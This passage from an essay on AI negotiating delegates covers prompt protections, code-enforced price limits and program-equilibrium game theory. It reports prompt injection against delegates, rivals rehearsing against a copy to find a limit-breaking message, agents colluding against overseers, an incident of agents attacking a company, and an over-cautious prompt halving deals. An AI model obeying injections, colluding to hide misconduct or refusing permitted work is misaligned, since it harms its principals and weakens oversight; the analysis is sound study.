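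The two effects are almost equal, whereas Sadab and colleagues found that the holder mattered far more than the requester. Zhu and colleagues' results are closer to Sadab and colleagues'. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Both sides of a sale have something the other wants, so the donation game may exaggerate how much depends on one side.

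Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively, which had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. A rival who reads "negotiate hard" in a prompt therefore has little reason to expect a tougher delegate, though he may learn something from a specific price.

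Employees often couldn't tell that a weaker model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A principal may not discover that its delegate conceded too much. The trial also took place among friendly colleagues, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would handle determined attempts to manipulate them.

### Better prompts and limits in code

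Liu tried three protections on Qwen3.5-9B. The first was a checklist of duties the model had to go through before each step. The second was a long prompt from a different benchmark, PrincipalBench, that told the model to distrust the other side and reveal nothing private. The third was ordinary code that checked binding steps, such as accepting an offer.

| Protection | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Went beyond the limit | Acted without approval | Disclosed a secret | Followed an injected instruction |
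|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 59% | 4% | 12% | 54% | 57% |
| Checklist | 30% | 55% | 3% | 8% | 49% | 20% |
| PrincipalBench prompt | 23% | 26% | 3% | 3% | 35% | 10% |
| Code check | 33% | 54% | 0% | 2% | 57% | 35% |

Both prompts made the model much less likely to follow injected instructions, even allowing for variation between runs. But the checklist didn't improve faithful success, and the PrincipalBench prompt reduced it because the model made less than half as many deals. Excessive caution weakens a commitment too. If player 2's delegate also rejects half of all high offers, a high offer earns player 1 only 50 cents on average. Player 1 then does better with a low offer if the delegate accepts more than one in ten low offers.

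The code check didn't significantly change faithful success either, but it eliminated agreements beyond the limit, which is the part of the mandate that a rival most needs to believe. It didn't affect secrets because it never read the messages. Liu tested these protections on only one model, but the check should work in much the same way on others because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

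Liu, Chen and colleagues used a similar rule to train their buyer. Their software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, but the buyer still learned to take 84% of the range above that cost. A limit in code protects only the figure the principal sets, so if player 2 wants $5, the limit has to be $5. If it were set at the lowest price player 2 could tolerate, anything above that would depend on the model's bargaining skill.

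Code works well for terms that software can read as a number or a fixed choice:

- the lowest or highest acceptable price
- total spending over a period
- a deadline
- which accounts the delegate may pay
- which documents it may send without approval

Simple code works badly for anything that depends on meaning. A filter can block the exact figure "$3,600" but may miss a sentence that makes the figure easy to guess. Such code also cannot judge whether the goods match their description or whether a discount is fair compensation for a delay.

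Side promises are a particular problem for a price limit. Suppose player 1 can't persuade the delegate to accept less than $5 but gets it to promise him a $4 credit on his next purchase. The price field still shows $5, so the contract passes the check. Player 2 could prevent this by having the code generate the final contract from fixed fields and announcing that nothing else in the conversation is binding. Under the rule of apparent authority, player 1 would struggle to argue that he reasonably relied on the promise if he had seen that announcement. But the delegate could then no longer agree to useful terms that don't fit the form.

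The principal could require its own approval for such terms, but that gives up the commitment. Approval may also be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission, so a delegate that asks often enough may get approval from someone who hasn't considered the request.

The check also has to run somewhere the delegate can't reach. Many AI agents can write files and run programs, so an injected instruction might lead one to change its own limit. Keeping the check on a separate system, with a key the delegate doesn't have, would prevent this.

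## Games between programs and the cost of being transparent

If both sides delegate to software, each side's program can read the other's before it acts, so one mandate can depend on what the other contains. The flexible lawyer in the divorce example similarly cooperated only with another flexible lawyer, but that relied on lawyers knowing each other's types, whereas a program can check the other side's code directly.

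### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) started from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his model, each player submits a program, and each program can read the others before it chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player could do better by submitting a different program.

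His main example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

When the players choose in person, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A visible promise to cooperate doesn't help, because if the rival believes it, they will defect and earn 3. Tennenholtz's program makes the promise conditional. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

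If both players submit this program, the files match and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits anything else, the files no longer match, so player 2's program defects and player 1 gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore has no reason to switch. Katz's theorem on hidden contracts depends on a rival who cannot react to a change of mandate, whereas here any change alters the rival's move.

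Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because nobody can gain by cooperating with a program that always defects.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games by giving every program an agreed plan and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. In the market with firms A and B, each firm could submit a program that produces 3 units if the other firm's program is identical and 12 if it isn't. If both do, each earns 18, compared with 16 in the ordinary equilibrium. A firm that submits anything else earns nothing, because its competitor's 12 units push the price to zero. This method can support many other divisions of the profit, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the firms will choose.

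Programs can reach some outcomes only by randomising together. Kalai and colleagues describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms randomise separately and have equal expected profits, each can expect at most about 2.8, by the author's calculation. Kalai and colleagues use a joint lottery to which both sides contribute, so neither can rig the result. If the lottery picks each firm to enter alone half the time, each expects 5.

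Conditional rules can also contradict each other. If two retailers each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by requiring every permitted advertisement to produce a definite price against every other one. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish and output an action.

### Cooperation without identical code

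The exact-copy rule is fragile. If an engineer at one company renames a variable, that company's program keeps the same logic but no longer matches the other, so both defect.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other instead. Its main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches every proof up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. Against a program that always defects, the search fails because the proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot defects too. For the same reason, no program can exploit DupocBot.

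When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the two nevertheless cooperate if the search allows long enough proofs. Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of this statement exists, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
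3. The proof system can establish step 2 by examining the code.
4. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, holds that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
5. A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

This argument doesn't rely on comparing the two files, so the programs can still cooperate if their code is worded differently. Cooperation is also an equilibrium, because if a player switches to a program that defects against DupocBot, DupocBot will defect in return.

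The program's default matters more than one might expect. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of it defect against each other, and DupocBot exploits it, even though CupodBot sounds like the more generous program. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot exploits CupodBot, which had been an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, DupocBot must be the one that defects.

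These programs are hard to use in practice. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes mathematically because running the proof searches would take too much computation. The programs are also only a few lines long, whereas a language model has billions of weights. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless to formally verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. He recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the three highest-scoring programs ignored it and played randomly.

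### When programs see only part of each other

A rival usually knows something about a delegate without being able to read all of it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. At full transparency, the list contains only the actual opponent, and at zero transparency it is the same whichever program the opponent submitted.

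With zero transparency, the game between programs reduces to the original game. If player 2's program receives the same list whatever player 1 submits, it also makes the same move. Player 1 can then choose the best reply to that move, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

Duclaux and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when the programs do learn something. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program, it could submit another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. If both players can do this, and neither randomises over programs, the only possible outcomes are the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game. For example, if player 2 sees only how player 1's program behaves on a set of test inputs, player 1 can change the program's behaviour on all other inputs. Showing a rival a lot of information is therefore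 useless if none of it constrains the decision the rival cares about. A published prompt, for instance, reveals little if private harness code can turn "reject" into "accept".

For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs and the payoffs in the table above. Under full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria:

- Both sides always cooperate, and each gets 2.
- Both sides randomise in a way that gives each an average of 1.5.
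- Both sides always defect, and each gets nothing.

They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation.

They then varied how cautious the programs were and how transparent they were. Transparency ranged from 0 to 1 and measured the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. A program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were certain.

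Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals came from similarities in the code. For programs that required certainty, the threshold was full transparency.

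In Bagwell's model, the slightest noise can destroy commitment because the follower ignores unexpected reports. The programs in this experiment instead act on whatever signal they receive, because they are coded to. This may be an advantage of delegating to software, but only if the rival believes that its opponent's program will respond to the signal.

Eight short programs are a small sample, and Duclaux and colleagues didn't prove that more transparency always helps. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If it is resolved the other way, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

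### Cooperation against an overseer

Cooperation between two programs can harm other people. If programs limit firms A and B to 3 units each, customers pay 6 per unit instead of 4.

Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about cases where developers have AI systems check one another. Suppose each of two models gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. Staying silent is then cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and reading each other's code could help the models collude against the human overseer. The paper therefore recommends controlling how much such systems can learn about one another.

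It cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to the reports it draws on, some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This shows that agents can help each other to their own detriment, but not that they did so because they could inspect each other. Duclaux and colleagues expect frontier language models to collude more as transparency increases, but they didn't test any in their experiments.

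The warning still matters for delegation, because delegates, like their principals, could use open weights and attestation. Two purchasing agents that could verify each other might more easily cooperate against their employers' interests.

### Language models that read code and prose

A language model can read another program without proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability with 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers removed comments and disguised names so that models couldn't rely on labels such as "tit for tat".

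The best model, o4-mini, judged 88% of programs correctly when only their class names were disguised and 84% when every name was meaningless. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage the copies could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

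All three types generally scored best against the cooperative models, which were moderately exploited. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't substantially outperform them. In simulated populations where successful types spread, the pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

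The models also mostly stopped using transparency as commitment. In the first stage, their programs often read the opponent's code while running. Later programs did this much less, and the models instead adapted to what they had seen in earlier stages. About 90% of the later strategies reacted to the opponent's previous program. A principal who publishes a delegate's code should therefore expect rivals to study it for their own purposes.

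Glass replaced code with ordinary prose. In his game, one player, the dictator, can split a sum of 60 equally or keep it all. The dictator follows a written strategy, which can base the choice on the text of the other player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and determined what the dictator's strategy required. Glass tested nine strategies in all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself.

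| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other player would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those who are too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78.

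Programs written in prose don't need matching code, but the model that interprets them gains some power over the result. When Mirror meets Mirror, the text fits "both share" and "both take" equally well. The model chose sharing, so part of the cooperation came from the model.

The game also assumes that the judge carries out each strategy faithfully. A real delegate might depart from its published strategy, and a rival could write a document to mislead the reader. Conditional strategies can clash even without any deception. Cooperation coalition takes from players who always share, because their generosity also rewards selfish players. Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from those who always share. The two strategies therefore take from each other, although both share with Mirror and with copies of themselves.

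### A sale with a visible mandate

In the author's own example, a seller has an item that cost her 60 and a buyer values it at 100, so a sale creates a gain of 40 for them to divide. Suppose they would split it equally if neither could see the other's mandate. If the buyer can read the seller's mandate, he offers the lowest price it allows.

| What the buyer can read | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
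|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| A rule to refuse anything under 90 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| A willingness to accept 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The seller gets 10 more than an even split would give her if she shows the firm rule, but 20 less if she shows her reservation value. Liu found a similar loss in tests where a delegate stated its limit.

The firm rule is also risky if the seller doesn't know what the item is worth to the buyer. A buyer who values it at 85 will walk away from a price of 90, although both sides could have gained from a trade. If the chance of meeting such a buyer is more than 4 in 9, the seller would do better with even splits. She could instead publish a minimum of 85, which would earn her 25 from either buyer.

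Being able to show a mandate can hurt even a seller who keeps it private. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100 and thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be 60 or 75. If sellers can't prove their costs, he offers 75. This always gets him the item, for a gain of 25, whereas an offer of 60 would succeed only half the time, for an average gain of 20. A seller whose cost is 60 therefore earns 15.

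Now suppose sellers can prove their costs. Those with a cost of 75 lose nothing by doing so, since they still receive 75. The buyer can then treat silence as a sign that the cost is 60 and offer only 60, so the low-cost seller earns nothing. In another equilibrium, nobody discloses and the buyer keeps offering 75, but the seller can't be sure which equilibrium she will face. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a general class of such games and finds that a party able to disclose evidence can be worse off in some equilibria than if it had none.

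Humans usually find it difficult to prove what someone would accept. But an AI delegate's prompt may state this exactly, and a rival who knows that can ask why the principal won't show the prompt.

### When a delegate needs to be unpredictable

In some games, a player does best if the rival can't predict what it will do. Suppose a smuggler hides goods in one of two warehouses, and an inspector can search only one of them. If the inspector uses a program that always searches the first warehouse, a smuggler who reads the program will always use the second.

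The program can still be public if it chooses at random. Tennenholtz's programs can output probabilities as well as fixed moves. If the inspector's program picks each warehouse half the time, the inspector catches the smuggler half the time, even if the smuggler has read the program. The result of the random draw has to stay secret until the smuggler has chosen a warehouse.

A language model is a poor source of this randomness because each model favours some options, as Miao and colleagues found. If an inspector's model picks the first warehouse 60% of the time, a smuggler with a copy can discover this by asking it repeatedly. He then uses the second warehouse, and the inspector catches him only 40% of the time. Ordinary code in the harness could draw the random number instead.

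Randomising protects the inspector, but it would undermine a seller's firm price limit. If the seller's program accepted 60 half the time, the buyer could expect to gain 20 by offering 60, compared with 10 by paying 90.

### Rivals who practise against a copy

A rival can use a copy of a delegate to find its weaknesses as well as to confirm that it is tough. Suppose one message in 1,000 would persuade the delegate to break its limit. In a real negotiation, a rival buyer might get to try only a few messages. With a copy, he could try about 3,000 in private and have a 95% chance of finding one that works. He would then open the real negotiation with that message.

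Glass argues more generally that no visible strategy is best against every opponent, because someone could always write another strategy that recognises it and responds specifically to it. Open weights make this easier, since the rival can also train a negotiator against the delegate.

There is still little direct evidence. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive models could study their opponents' programs and were told to exploit them, but gained little. That is mildly reassuring, although the programs were short and the opponents could rewrite them after every stage. A delegate with a fixed public mandate can't adapt like this without weakening its commitment. Neither Glass nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested a rival that had practiced thousands of times against a negotiating language model.

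Korgul and colleagues found that injections often carry over from one model to another, so keeping the model private offers limited protection. A rival might find a useful injection by practising on a different model.

### Showing the rule and hiding the reservation value

The seller wants the buyer to see her rule against selling below 90 but not the figure of 60. She can reveal one without the other because an AI delegate's mandate has separate parts. She could publish the few lines of harness code that block any sale under 90 and keep the model, its prompt and her costs private. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a private program contains the rule. The buyer would then have less to gain from practising against a copy, because no message to the model could get him a price below 90.

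A seller who publishes only part of its AI delegate's prompt can make a credible commitment only if the private part can't override the public part. If a line in the private part can switch off a public rule, such as a price check, the seller can deviate undetected, and the buyer has no reason to believe the rule.

A fixed rule still loses the sale to a buyer who values the item at 85. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) offer a different approach, in which a player discloses private information only under certain conditions. Earlier research on games between programs had largely ignored private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton give conditions under which such disclosure can lead to an *ex post efficient* outcome, meaning that, given everyone's actual private information, no other outcome would make one player better off without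 making another worse off. They also show that programs can disclose information this way in an equilibrium where no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

In the sale, the seller's program could be written to reveal her cost only to a program that reveals the buyer's value and is bound to accept the price halfway between the two. This application and its figures are again the author's own. With a cost of 60 and a value of 100, the price is 80. If the value is 85 instead, the price is 72.50 and the sale still goes ahead. The buyer's side learns that the seller would have accepted 60 but can't use this to lower the price.

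| Seller's approach | Seller's gain if the buyer's value is 100 | Seller's gain if it is 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a minimum of 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Publish a minimum of 85 | 25 | 25 |
| Disclose conditionally and split the gain | 20 | 12.50 |

A seller who can commit first and knows roughly what buyers will pay does better with a well-chosen minimum price than with conditional disclosure. Conditional disclosure is more useful when she knows little about the buyer, or when both sides could publish firm limits and end up with no deal.

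It also requires figures that the other side can check. A program can reveal the cost recorded in its files, but its principal chose what to put there. If the seller enters a cost of 80 instead of 60, the halfway price rises from 80 to 90. An invoice might prove what the seller paid for the item, but a buyer rarely has a document proving what it is worth to him.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different systems may implement commitments in incompatible ways. A marketplace could avoid much of this by giving both sides the same short program for setting the price. Each side could then confirm that the other was running an exact copy, as Tennenholtz's method requires, while keeping its own model and prompt private.
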